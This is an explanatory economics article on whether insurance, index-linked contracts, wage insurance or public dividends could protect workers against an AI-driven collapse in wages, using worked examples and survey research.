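# Financial insurance against an AI-driven collapse in wages

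## What exactly would a worker be insuring against?

Financial insurance against an AI-driven wage collapse is any arrangement made in advance to pay people if artificial intelligence causes a large and lasting fall in what most of them can earn. Examples include ordinary insurance policies, contracts that pay out when a wage statistic drops, company shares and options, and universal basic capital, a policy that gives every citizen an ownership stake in productive assets. The value of each to a worker depends on the loss it has to cover, and "losing your job to AI" can refer to several losses of very different sizes.

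### What future pay is worth

Economists call the present value of a person's future earnings from work that person's human capital. "Present value" means that a dollar due in ten years counts for less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn interest in the meantime. If someone earns W a year for T more years, and the interest rate after inflation is r, then

human capital = W × [1 − (1 + r)^(−T)] / r

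Suppose a 35-year-old worker earns $80,000 a year, has $100,000 in savings, and will work until 67, with pay that rises only with inflation. At an interest rate of 3%, the formula multiplies her salary by about 20.4, which makes her human capital roughly $1.63 million. At 5%, it is about $1.26 million. In either case, her savings are only 6 or 7% of her total wealth, and the rest is the value of her future pay.

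A wage collapse need not destroy all of that. A convenient working figure for the loss is ten years' salary, or $800,000, about half her human capital at the 3% rate. She would lose roughly that much if her pay halved tomorrow and never recovered, or if it held up until she was 47 or 48 and then stopped altogether. The figure leaves out taxes, benefits and the chance that AI makes the things she buys cheaper, so it is only a rough guide to how much cover she would need.

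### Four different losses

The table puts rough prices on four things that could happen to her, using the 3% rate. The lengths and percentages are illustrations.

| Loss | What happens to the worker | Cost in today's money | Who loses at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell of unemployment | Four months without pay, then a similar job | $27,000 | Few others, outside recessions |
| Lasting pay cut after changing occupation | 15% less pay until retirement | $245,000 | Others who had to leave the same kind of work |
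| Decline of one occupation | She stays, and pay in the occupation drops 13% | $212,000 | Everyone in the occupation |
| General wage collapse | Pay halves in nearly every occupation | About $800,000 | Almost all workers |

Unemployment benefits are meant to address the $27,000 loss, but a layoff often leads to a lasting pay cut as well. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports US government figures on people who lost long-held full-time jobs between 2023 and 2025 and then found full-time work again. About 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey. The article also describes research by Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei, who found that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than others who had lost jobs, and were roughly 10 percentage points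 more likely to be unemployed a year later. It is too early to call those losses permanent, but in Goldman's data going back to 1979, people who lost a job to technology had slower earnings growth for years afterwards. Wage insurance is designed for this kind of loss and makes up part of the difference when a new job pays less.

The decline of an occupation is harder to define, because pay and employment can move in opposite directions. *Beyond Job Displacement*, by Autor and Thompson, compares two clerical jobs that both seemed likely to disappear when computers arrived. Over about four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose 39% while their employment fell 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13% while their employment grew 175%. Autor and Thompson argue that software took over the simple parts of the accounting clerk's job, such as filing and arithmetic, and left the difficult parts to fewer,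 better-paid people. In the inventory clerk's job, it took over the difficult parts, tracking and pricing, so many more people could do the remaining work and pay fell. Insurance against falling wages in an occupation would therefore have paid nothing to the accounting clerks who lost their jobs, and insurance against falling employment would have paid nothing to the inventory clerks.

In all of these cases the worker can still move, at some cost, into work that pays. A general wage collapse removes that option. Autor and Thompson treat it as a separate scenario, in which machines do expert work better and more cheaply than people, and human expertise of every kind loses its economic value.

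### Why pooling works for unemployment and fails for a collapse

Suppose 10,000 workers agree to share the cost of unemployment. Each has a 5% chance of losing $25,000 in any year, independently of the others. On average 500 of them claim, for a total of $12.5 million, or $1,250 per member. The number of claims varies little from year to year, with a standard deviation of about 22. A year with more than 565 claims is very rare, and another $165 or so per member would cover 565 claims. Each member can therefore insure against a $25,000 loss for a little over $1,400 a year.

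If the odds and the loss stay the same but the loss strikes all 10,000 members together or not at all, the average cost per member is still $1,250 a year and the fund still collects $12.5 million. In a year when the loss strikes, however, claims are $250 million and the fund can pay only five cents on the dollar. Recruiting more members does not help, since each brings one more premium and one more claim. The fund could build up reserves, but it would need twenty years of premiums without a claim (ignoring interest), and at these odds the chance of twenty clear years is only 36%. To be certain of paying, it would have to hold $25,000 for every member from the start, and members could have saved that much without a pool. The sum needed to cover a wage collapse would be $800,000 each.

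Economists call a risk aggregate when it strikes most people at once, so pooling it among them does not remove it. Real unemployment lies between the two examples. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported Goldman economist Joseph Briggs's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, so many claims would arrive together. A government can borrow to get an unemployment scheme through a recession because wages, and the taxes on them, recover afterwards, but they would not recover after a lasting collapse.

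### Who gains what workers lose

If AI cut all workers' wages at once, the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software and the companies that own them) could still gain enough to cover the loss. Suppose an economy has $100 of income, with $60 going to workers and $40 to owners. AI then doubles total income to $200 but halves wages to $30, so the owners receive $170. If they had promised beforehand to give workers $30 if this happened, workers would be back at $60 and the owners would still have $140, three and a half times what they started with. In years when it didn't happen, workers would pay the owners a small sum for the promise. A war or an epidemic shrinks total income, so a promise of this kind would only shift the loss from some people to others.

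*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models a milder version of the same pattern. In its "extreme" scenario, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, and the labour share, which is the fraction of national income paid to workers, falls from 60% to 45%. If the share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, workers as a group receive almost exactly what they would have received without AI, while the income of capital owners is about 80% higher. But pay in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) ends up 11.5% below its path without AI, and pay in all other occupations 34% above it. In principle, workers who gain, such as electricians, could insure workers who lose, such as accountants. The paper doesn't assign a probability to any of its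 scenarios.

So the worker needs a hedge, an asset that gains value when something else she depends on loses value. A household that heats with oil can hedge by owning shares in an oil producer, since the shares tend to do well when heating oil is expensive. The purest form of hedge is a state-contingent claim, an asset that pays only if a stated event occurs. An example is a ticket that pays $1 if fewer than half of American adults are in the labour force in 2040, and nothing otherwise. With 800,000 such tickets, the 35-year-old would receive her ten years' salary if that happened.

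Often nobody sells the ticket. Economists call markets incomplete when people cannot trade some risks because no asset pays out on them. Where a ticket does exist, it may pay out at a different time, or in a different amount, from the loss it is meant to cover, a problem called basis risk. For example, if pay halved but people kept working because they needed the money, the 2040 ticket would pay nothing. It would also pay people who had lost no income to AI if the population aged and more adults retired comfortably.

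### The labour market in late 2026

American data do not yet show anything like a wage collapse. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026), but unemployment still fell to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that unemployment fell because the workforce shrank, by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. Hourly pay rose 3% over twelve months while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's work bought slightly less than a year earlier, but nothing in that small gap points to AI in particular.

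Counts of AI layoffs are low too. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists found 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026. They included only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, which leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Monthly cuts for which employers cited AI fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Goldman also estimated that construction work connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

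AI may be having a larger effect on hiring. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported an estimate by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would have produced. The two groups attribute the gap to people whom employers never hired, but caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Using payroll data, Stanford economists found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers.

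This matters more for insurance than the number of layoffs. A graduate who never gets a first job has no dismissal to prove and no previous salary to protect, so insurance against job loss would not cover her.

### Would wages fall at all?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 people with a proven record of accurate forecasting, and 401 members of the public. Some questions assumed "rapid" progress, in which AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. On that assumption, the median economist expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute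 roughly half of the drop, about 10 million jobs, to AI, and the rest to ageing and other trends.

There is a lot of uncertainty around that median. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, puts the economists' 80% range for participation in 2050 at 45.5% to 61%. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, before seeing anything that AI systems have done since February 2026.

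Employment and the labour share can fall without a wage collapse, and the median economist did not forecast one. Under rapid AI progress, the economists expected the labour share to fall from about 55% to 45% by 2050 (the Anthropic paper starts from a different figure), but they also expected median household income, after inflation, to rise from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000. That is more than the $92,000 they forecast under slow progress. Household income includes benefits and returns on savings, so the income forecast is weaker evidence about pay than it looks. The AI professionals were gloomier, forecasting a labour share of 40% and a median income of $95,000, but they did not forecast a collapse either.

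Other economists take the possibility seriously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) draws on a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines take over all work within twenty years. Output growth rises from about 2% a year to 18%, and wages collapse. This case matters most for designing a hedge, because it is where workers lose the most and owners are most able to compensate them.

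Much of the disagreement comes down to whether some work stays out of the machines' reach. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, employers give each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine, so a person gets the task only if

wage ≤ cost of renting the machine × (human output per hour ÷ machine output per hour)

The 35-year-old earns about $40 an hour. If a machine does the same hour's work for $10, no employer will pay her more than $10 for it, and she has to look for tasks that machines still do worse or at a higher cost. As long as such tasks remain and the economy needs them, growth can raise the pay for them. The paper argues that wages typically rise in the long run because firms keep building machines until capital earns only its usual return, which leaves the gains to labour. But while machines are still scarce, their owners take much of the gain, and a worker in mid-career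 may not have enough working years left to wait for wages to rise.

The argument also depends on some tasks still requiring people. The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. If machines could do every task for $10 an hour, the ceiling would apply in every occupation she might move to, and it would fall further as machines got cheaper. More evidence about the speed of AI progress may not settle the matter. Karger and colleagues found that economists' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagree about when it will arrive.

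## Why can a worker not buy this cover from an insurer?

If job losses were independent, a pool of 10,000 workers could insure itself against ordinary unemployment for a little over $1,400 a year each. Yet private insurers sell almost no unemployment insurance, though they sell life, health and home insurance to millions of people. Correlated losses are only part of the reason, because in most years people lose their jobs for separate reasons and at separate times. Workers also differ in their chances of losing a job, know something about their own chances, and have some control over whether they lose their jobs, whereas the calculation assumed that every member had the same 5% chance and could do nothing to change it.

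### How a pool empties

Suppose the 10,000 workers still lose their jobs at an average rate of 5% a year, and each job loss costs $25,000, but some workers are less likely to lose their jobs than others. Each dislikes risk enough to pay up to 50% more than her expected loss for cover.

| Number of workers | Chance of losing the job | Expected loss | Most each would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | $500 | $750 |
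| 4,000 | 5% | $1,250 | $1,875 |
| 1,000 | 20% | $5,000 | $7,500 |

An insurer that knew each worker's risk of losing her job could charge her a little over her expected loss, and everyone would buy. If only the workers know their own risk, the insurer has to charge them all the same premium. A premium of $1,250 would cover the claims if everyone joined, but the 5,000 safest workers won't pay more than $750, so they stay out. Of the 5,000 who remain, 400 will lose their jobs, so the premium has to rise to $2,000. That is too much for the 4,000 workers with a 5% risk, who leave as well. Only the 1,000 riskiest are left, paying $5,000 each. If some of them have heard that their office is about to close, the premium can rise again and drive out the others.

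Economists call it adverse selection when the people who know they are at high risk buy the most cover. In the example, 9,000 people who would gladly have paid a fair price go without cover, even though nobody has lied.

AI probably makes the problem worse for cover on a single job. A paralegal knows how much of her work software already does and whether her firm has started testing better software, whereas an insurer can see her occupation, employer and salary.

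### What workers know about their own jobs

In *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (2017), the Harvard economist Nathaniel Hendren investigated whether adverse selection could explain the missing market. He used an American survey of people over 50 and their spouses, in which those in work estimated their percentage chance of losing their job within twelve months. The survey later recorded whether they had.

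The answers were poor forecasts, averaging 15.7% when only 3.1% of people lost their jobs involuntarily. But they did contain information that the insurer doesn't have, which is all that matters here. Hendren controlled for age, sex, region, industry, occupation, pay and length of service, which is more than private insurers had used to price such policies. For every 10 percentage points that people added to their answer, their chance of losing the job was still about 0.8 points higher. Controlling for their medical conditions as well made almost no difference.

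People also acted on what they knew. Spouses who had not been working were 2 percentage points more likely to start if their partner put the chance of losing their own job above 50% than if their partner put it at zero. On average, 3.9% of spouses started work. In a second survey, households cut their food spending by 2.7% in the year before the main earner became unemployed. People who spend less on food because they expect to be laid off would presumably buy insurance for the same reason.

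To see whether a market could survive this, Hendren compared the mark-up that insurers would need with the mark-up that workers would pay, both measured against the worker's own expected loss. For small risks, the first is roughly

mark-up needed = (average risk of everyone at least as likely to claim as the buyer ÷ the buyer's own risk) − 1

In the pool above, a worker with a 5% risk has to share a policy with people whose average risk is 8%, so the insurer needs a mark-up of 60%. She would pay a mark-up of at most 50%, so she does not buy. For real workers, Hendren estimated that the mark-up would have to be at least 70%, and his central estimates were above 300%.

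He used workers' spending to estimate what they would pay for cover. Food spending falls by about 7% when people become unemployed, or 9% after allowing for cuts they made in advance. Someone with a typical dislike of risk would pay a mark-up of about 20% to avoid a drop of that size. A different method, based on how far people cut back when they learn that they may lose their jobs, gives nearly 60%. For a worker with a 3% chance of losing her job, the fair price of $1,000 of cover is $30. She would pay between $36 and $48, but the insurer would need at least $51 and probably more than $120.

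The result is less secure at the bottom of that range. If people dislike risk more than Hendren assumed in his main calculation, the second method gives a mark-up of 87%, which is above his minimum of 70% but far below 300%. His data on beliefs come mainly from older workers and end in 2013, well before current AI systems, although he found much the same pattern in people aged 55 and under.

An insurer could refuse claims in the first year to keep out people who already expect to be laid off, but this would only partly work. People who lost their jobs within a year of the survey had given answers about 20 points higher than people who kept theirs. The gap was about 9 points for those who lost their jobs in the second year, and still about 5 for those who lost them eight years later.

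### The policies that insurers do sell

At least two American companies have tried to sell job-loss cover. PayCheck Guardian began selling it in 2008 and stopped in 2009. Hendren quotes industry consultants, who explained that buyers "know their situation better than an insurance company might." A later product, IncomeAssure, topped up state unemployment benefits to as much as half of a worker's pay. Since the state paid 30 to 40% of pay, the policy added only 10 to 20%, and Hendren roughly calculates that its price was more than six times the expected payout.

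Where insurers still sell job-loss cover, it tends to be small and attached to another product. Indians usually can't buy it separately, according to a guide in the Indian newspaper Patrika (2026). Insurers add it to home, accident or critical-illness policies, largely to help people keep up their loan payments, and some policies pay for three months at most. It covers salaried staff of registered companies, but not the self-employed, and usually not temporary or contract workers.

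Most of the other conditions guard against one of the two problems. A waiting period of 30 to 90 days keeps out people who have just heard bad news about their jobs. Insurers pay nothing to people who resign, retire or lose their job during probation, and may refuse people dismissed for poor performance, since workers have some control over most of these. Selling the cover as an add-on probably helps too, because many buyers came for the home insurance. Even so, Hendren cites earlier research that found some selection among companies that insure mortgage payments against job loss.

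India has no general rule on whether job-loss insurance covers a layoff caused by AI. Patrika advises workers to check the policy and the reason given in the termination letter, because employers often don't mention AI. For the 35-year-old on $80,000, three months' cover would pay $20,000 even if it replaced her whole salary. That is 2.5% of the $800,000 she could lose in a wage collapse.

At least one company, Automation Assurance, is advertising something more ambitious. Its web page, *AI Insurance*, promises knowledge workers protection against "income erosion" and displacement. The page names no insurer, price or terms, and visitors can only sign up to hear when the company launches. This suggests that someone expects demand for such cover, but it doesn't show that anyone can supply it.

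### How cover changes behaviour

Insurers also face moral hazard, which is the tendency of people to change their behaviour after buying cover in ways that make the insured loss more likely or larger. Insurance on earnings can encourage this in three ways.

The most familiar problem is that insured people look less hard for work. Suppose a policy paid the 35-year-old 90% of her old salary, or $72,000 a year, for as long as she had no job. A new job at $80,000 would leave her only $8,000 better off, and one at $60,000 would leave her $12,000 worse off. She might sensibly turn down the $60,000 job even if she would never get a better one. Lower benefits and time limits reduce the problem, but they also reduce the cover.

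A policy against a lasting fall in pay can also keep people in a disappearing occupation or attract new people to it. Suppose bookkeepers earn $60,000 today and will earn $30,000 in ten years, while electricians will keep earning $55,000. A student who expects this should train as an electrician. If she can buy a policy that guarantees her $60,000 as a bookkeeper, she should train as a bookkeeper and let the insurer pay the difference. The insurer could refuse new entrants, but it would still be paying existing bookkeepers to remain bookkeepers.

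Employers also pose a problem for insurers, because they decide when a layoff happens and write the termination letter. If staff have generous insurance, a company can dismiss them with less resistance and offer less severance pay. A worker who was planning to leave anyway might ask her manager to call it a redundancy. American unemployment insurance partly addresses this with an "experience-rated" payroll tax, under which an employer that lays off more people pays a higher rate on the staff who remain (The Japan Times, 2023). A private insurer dealing only with the worker cannot impose such a charge on her employer. The tax is also much less effective if a company replaces nearly everyone, since there is little payroll left to tax.

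Moral hazard makes cover more expensive, but by itself it wouldn't stop insurers from selling it. Hendren points out that a very small policy hardly changes the buyer's behaviour and still has some value to them, so an insurer could sell it at a profit. Adverse selection can make even that small policy unprofitable, because the people who buy it tend to be those most likely to claim.

Insurance against a lasting pay cut is also hard to offer because an insurer can't easily tell why someone earns less. She may have lost work to a machine, or she may have chosen shorter hours or a job she likes better. A contract that pays when a wage index falls avoids this problem, since no single worker can move the index.

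Some changes in behaviour are welcome. *Cautious Careers* (Clymo, Denderski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed employed Americans and found that, on average, they wanted 1.63% more pay for each extra percentage point of annual unemployment risk in a new job. For the 35-year-old, that is about $1,300 a year. If losing the job meant only four months without pay, an extra point of risk would cost her about $270 a year on average, much less than the extra pay she would want. If it also meant a 15% pay cut until retirement, the average cost would be about $2,700, roughly twice that extra pay.

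Clymo and colleagues built a model of the labour market in which workers are too cautious because they can't insure themselves properly. Unemployment insurance encourages these workers to accept riskier but more productive jobs, which raises productivity by 1.3% but also increases job loss and unemployment. A private insurer would have to pay the extra unemployment claims and would receive none of the extra output, whereas a government recovers some of it in tax. The effect could matter for AI if the more productive jobs are in new companies that may not last, but the model would be of little help if there were no better jobs to move to.

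### What happens when everyone has to join

A government can stop workers from leaving the pool by making membership compulsory. In the example, all 10,000 workers would pay $1,250 and the scheme would break even. The 5,000 safest would pay $500 more than the cover was worth to them, so they would leave if membership were voluntary. Hendren thinks the failure of the private market might justify this kind of compulsion.

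Making insurance compulsory does not reduce moral hazard, so a public scheme's design has to address it. Unemployment insurance pays people until they find a job, whereas wage insurance pays them only once they have a new job that pays less than their old one.

The best evidence comes from a programme that the United States ran for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied its permanent version, which began in 2009. The programme paid up to half the difference between a worker's old and new wages:

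annual payment = ½ × (old pay − new pay)

A worker whose annual pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year. Payments lasted up to two years and could not exceed $10,000 in total. Workers had to be at least 50 when they started the new job, and the job could not pay more than $50,000 a year. More than 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021, about $5,600 each on average.

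The age limit allowed Hyman and colleagues to compare people who had lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, who should otherwise have been very similar. They had records on 76,500 workers from about 1,000 companies. It also becomes easier to qualify for disability benefits at 50, so to remove that effect, they made the same comparison among workers whose companies had applied to the trade programme and been turned down.

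Being eligible for wage insurance raised a worker's chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. The difference had disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the insurance payments. That was about a quarter more than the $68,630 earned by workers just too young to qualify. Nearly all of the gain came from going back to work sooner.

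Hyman and colleagues found no sign that wage insurance led people to take lower-paid jobs, even though every $1,000 they gave up in pay cost them only $500. Eligible workers were also no more likely than others to change industry, though advocates of wage insurance had long hoped they would be. Cover of this size seems neither to keep people in a declining industry nor to help them leave it, at least at age 50.

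The programme also paid for itself, because the government's savings on unemployment benefits and its extra tax revenue together exceeded the wage insurance payments. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, warn that safety nets for displaced workers have failed before and could idle millions of people. That is a reasonable worry about benefits that stop when someone takes a job, but wage insurance payments start at that point, and this programme put more people in work.

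Other countries have had less success. A Canadian experiment that covered 75% of the pay gap had modest effects, and few people collected any money. The evaluators concluded that this was mainly because many couldn't find a full-time job within the required 26 weeks. A German scheme for workers over 50 also attracted few people, possibly because they had to apply before starting the new job.

The American results also come from a very small programme. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, and employers didn't know which applicants they were. If every displaced worker had wage insurance, some would get jobs that others would have taken. Employers might also offer less, knowing that the government would make up half of any cut. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that their cost calculation would change at that scale.

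### Public plans for AI, and what they would pay in a collapse

Several economists want to adapt these schemes for AI. Robert Litan has proposed wage insurance since the 1980s. *Wage insurance* (Litan, 2016) presented it as a way to help the American middle class that both parties might accept. According to Brookings (2016), the think tank that published the proposal, the government would supplement the pay of laid-off workers who took lower-paid jobs, in proportion to the pay they had lost. This would keep people in the labour force and, like unemployment benefits, support incomes in a recession. In October 2026, Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* argued for insuring workers against the disruption that AI causes in the labour market.

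Insurance for a transition is affordable only if wages eventually recover. Ioana Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* (2025) allows for the possibility that they won't by proposing two programmes side by side. "AI Adjustment Insurance" would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, all for a limited time. The "Digital Dividend" would be a small cash payment to everyone, financed by a tax on the digital sector. The insurance would provide most of the support if AI raised unemployment only temporarily, and the government would increase the dividend if jobs became permanently scarce.

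Suppose the 35-year-old is laid off in a collapse that has halved pay in every occupation. The table shows what she might receive if she finds a job paying $40,000, and if she finds no job. The American programme's age limit would exclude her, so the table shows what she might receive from it without that limit.

| Scheme | New job at half her old pay | No job |
|---|---|---|
| Private add-on with terms like India's | Up to three months' help before she starts | Up to three months' help |
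| US wage insurance | $10,000 in total | Nothing |
| Wage insurance at the same rate until retirement, with no cap | About $408,000 in today's money | Nothing |
| Marinescu's AI Adjustment Insurance | A top-up for a limited time | Unemployment benefits for a limited time |
| Marinescu's Digital Dividend | Whatever the government has set | The same |

The American programme would have covered just over 1% of her $800,000 loss. Without its limits, it would cover about half, but only if she had a new job, because it tops up the new wage. She would also get nothing if her employer kept her on and halved her pay, because this kind of wage insurance starts with a layoff.

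Wage insurance would also lose the advantage that let it pay for itself in the United States, where it got people back to work about three months sooner. Hyman and colleagues found that it worked about equally well in places with high and low unemployment, which suggests it would also work in an ordinary recession. But if there are far fewer jobs than people who want them, encouraging everyone to search harder mostly changes who gets the jobs.

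Paying for it would be harder still. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* warns that automation could sharply reduce the number of people who contribute to social insurance, just when more people need it. In the simple economy described earlier, AI cuts total wages from $60 to $30 and raises owners' income from $40 to $170. Making up half of the workers' loss would cost $15. Raising that from a tax on wages would take half of what workers still earned, and they would only be paying one another. A tax on the owners would take about 9% of their income.

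Any benefit reserved for victims of AI also needs a way to identify them. The trade programme had the same problem. Its investigators could demand confidential company records, but they still needed considerable discretion to separate jobs lost to imports from jobs lost to automation. They approved about 61% of applications. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* objects to special schemes partly for this reason. Nobody yet knows which jobs AI will affect, so the article recommends repairing ordinary unemployment insurance instead, which many workers can't get or can't easily claim. That is a good argument about layoffs in the next few years, but it doesn't help with a permanent collapse, because unemployment insurance is temporary too.

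The Digital Dividend avoids most of these difficulties. It requires no layoff, no previous salary and no proof that AI was responsible. Everyone receives it, so there is no adverse selection. People keep it when they take a job, so it discourages work less than a benefit they would lose. Marinescu argues that discouraging work matters less if jobs are scarce throughout the economy, since a person who stops looking leaves a vacancy for someone else. The tax falls on a sector whose profits should grow if machines take over the work.

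An equal payment is a crude replacement for lost earnings, though. A dividend of $20,000 a year would fully compensate someone whose pay had fallen from $40,000 to $20,000, but would cover only half of the 35-year-old's loss. To restore her old income, a government would have to pay everyone $40,000 a year, including people who had lost nothing. The dividend would also start small, and the design does not require future governments to raise it. She would be relying on a political decision made after the collapse had begun, whereas an insurance policy or a financial asset would give her a claim she already owned.

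## Could a contract pay out when an index of wages falls?

Adverse selection and moral hazard largely disappear if a payout depends on a published figure for average pay instead of one worker's pay. The Yale economist Robert Shiller has proposed such contracts since the early 1990s. Banks and exchanges have launched several related products, but most closed or hardly traded.

### Shiller's two proposals

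In *Macro Markets* (1993), Shiller proposed markets in claims on the income of whole countries or occupations. *Macro Markets and Financial Security* (Athanasoulis, Shiller and van Wincoop, 1999) explains how they would work. The owner of a claim on American national income would receive a fixed fraction of that income every year, much as a shareholder receives dividends. An American worker, whose pay already depends on the American economy, would sell claims on American income and buy claims on the rest of the world's.

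Few workers would trade such claims themselves, so a pension fund could do it for them. In the simplest version the worker pays nothing in advance, and each year the contract pays

payment = world output per person − home output per person

When the result is negative, the fund takes the money from her pension account.

This contract would protect her if her country fell behind the others, but it could make an AI-driven wage collapse worse. Suppose AI doubles home output per person from $100 to $200, world output per person rises from $100 to $150, and home wages per person fall from $60 to $30. A worker on the average wage would owe the $50 difference between home and world output, more than she earned. The average person in Athanasoulis and colleagues' example could pay because she also owns an average share of the country's capital, but a worker with few shares could not. Athanasoulis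 and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can sell off the risk to the whole world's income, since everyone is exposed to it.

Shiller's second proposal is closer to what a worker needs. In *The New Financial Order* (2003), he described "livelihood insurance", which pays when average income in an occupation falls. A review by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, gives the example of a root canal specialist who pays a yearly premium and receives quarterly payments if average income in her field drops below a set level. In Shiller's own example, a specialist in recombinant DNA receives half of the fall in the average income of people who started out in that field.

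### A contract for the 35-year-old

Suppose an index of average pay, adjusted for inflation, stands at 100 today. The 35-year-old on $80,000 buys a contract that runs until she is 67 and pays, whenever the index is below 100,

annual payment = $80,000 × (100 − index) ÷ 100

If the index falls to 50, she receives $40,000 a year, which restores her income to $80,000 if her own pay has also halved. If the fall came tomorrow and lasted, the payments would be worth about $816,000 today at a 3% interest rate, close to the $800,000 loss she is trying to cover.

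The contract gives her almost no reason to work less. In an occupation of 500,000 people, one average earner who quits lowers the average by 0.0002%. That would raise her annual payment by 16 cents, but she would lose her salary. If she finds a better job, she still receives the payment. The student choosing between bookkeeping and electrical work could buy a contract on bookkeepers' pay and still train as an electrician.

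Adverse selection should be weaker too. The law professor Michael Abramowicz argues in *Toward Livelihood Insurance*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, that workers are unlikely to know more than a seller about the prospects of a whole industry. That seems right for most workers, though someone at an AI company who has seen its unreleased models might be an exception.

Shiller wanted part of the payout to depend on the policyholder's own income and on whether she kept working or retrained. Abramowicz objects that this would bring back the problems that the index removes, and that an insurer would again have to assess every applicant. Shiller conceded that large policies might have to depend on the index alone.

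A contract tied to an index carries basis risk, which is the risk that the payout won't match the person's own loss. A bookkeeper whose firm fails in a good year for bookkeepers would receive nothing, and one who is promoted in a bad year would receive money she doesn't need. Athanasoulis and colleagues cite a study of Americans in seven occupational groups between 1968 and 1987. Indexes of the groups' pay explained between half and three-quarters of the variance in people's income changes over five years, excluding changes they had chosen themselves. Even a perfect hedge on the index would therefore have left 50 to 71% of the standard deviation of those income changes. The mismatch should be smaller in a general collapse, because nearly everyone's pay would fall, but the study period included no such collapse.

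Abramowicz suggests starting with policies that last a year or two and pay only after a 20% fall, because they would be cheap enough to attract the first buyers. If the 35-year-old's policy paid only for the part of a fall beyond 20%, a halving of the index would bring her $24,000 a year instead of $40,000. If it also lasted only one year, she would receive $24,000 once, and the next year's policy would start from the new, lower level of pay. Pay could also fall by 10% a year for seven years, ending up 52% lower, without triggering any of these one-year policies. Abramowicz answers that people can adapt to gradual change, partly by finding other work, but in a general wage collapse that work would pay badly too.

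### Wages, the labour share or GDP

The contract could instead pay out when the labour share falls. Owners of capital might prefer to sell this version, because they would pay when their own share of income had grown. But the labour share can fall while workers get richer. If it falls from 60% to 40% while output doubles from $100 to $200, total wages rise from $60 to $80. If the 35-year-old's pay follows the average, it rises by a third, from $80,000 to about $106,700. A contract that pays in proportion to the fall in the share would still give her a third of $80,000, or about $26,700 a year. She might want this if she cares about keeping up with the owners of capital. But it is wasteful as protection against poverty, because part of her premium buys payouts in years when she is better off.

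Shiller also proposed, with the economist Mark Kamstra, that governments sell shares in GDP. Kamstra and Shiller (2008), in *The Case for Trills*, designed a security for Canada that would pay one-trillionth of the country's GDP each year, hence the name "trill". In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Shiller on Trills* (2013), Shiller calculated that an American trill would have paid $15.09 over the previous year, and a Canadian one C$1.72. Governments might like trills because, as Kamstra and Shiller point out in their proposal for the United States, the payments fall in a recession, when tax revenue falls too. (Argentina has issued securities with a looser link to its GDP.)

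GDP includes profits as well as wages, so a trill pays the same whoever receives the income. If AI doubled output and halved wages, the payment on each trill would double, which would help a worker who owned some. But the payment would also double if output and wages doubled together, and the price she paid for the trill would have reflected that possibility. She would also need a great many trills, because to gain $40,000 a year when GDP doubled, she would already have to be receiving $40,000 a year from them.

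For the first policies, Abramowicz favours a different design that pays when an occupation's income falls relative to everyone else's. A seller covering many occupations could offer it cheaply, because it would rarely face large claims on all of them at once. If restaurant workers fall behind the average, some other group must have moved ahead of it. But the policy would pay nothing if all wages fell together.

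The table shows what the 35-year-old would receive each year from contracts that each cover $80,000 of pay with no threshold, and what would happen to the payment on a trill.

| Event | National average pay | Labour share | Her occupation's relative pay | Trill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles output and halves all pay | $40,000 | $60,000 | Nothing | Doubles |
| Output doubles, labour share falls from 60% to 40%, all pay rises by a third | Nothing | $26,700 | Nothing | Doubles |
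| A war halves output and all pay | $40,000 | Nothing | Nothing | Halves |
| Pay halves in her occupation only | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | About $40,000 | Hardly changes |

A contract on the absolute level of pay in her own occupation would cover her whenever her pay halved. It would also be the most expensive kind of wage contract, because it would pay out in the most circumstances, and it would need a good index for each occupation.

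### What the index would have to measure

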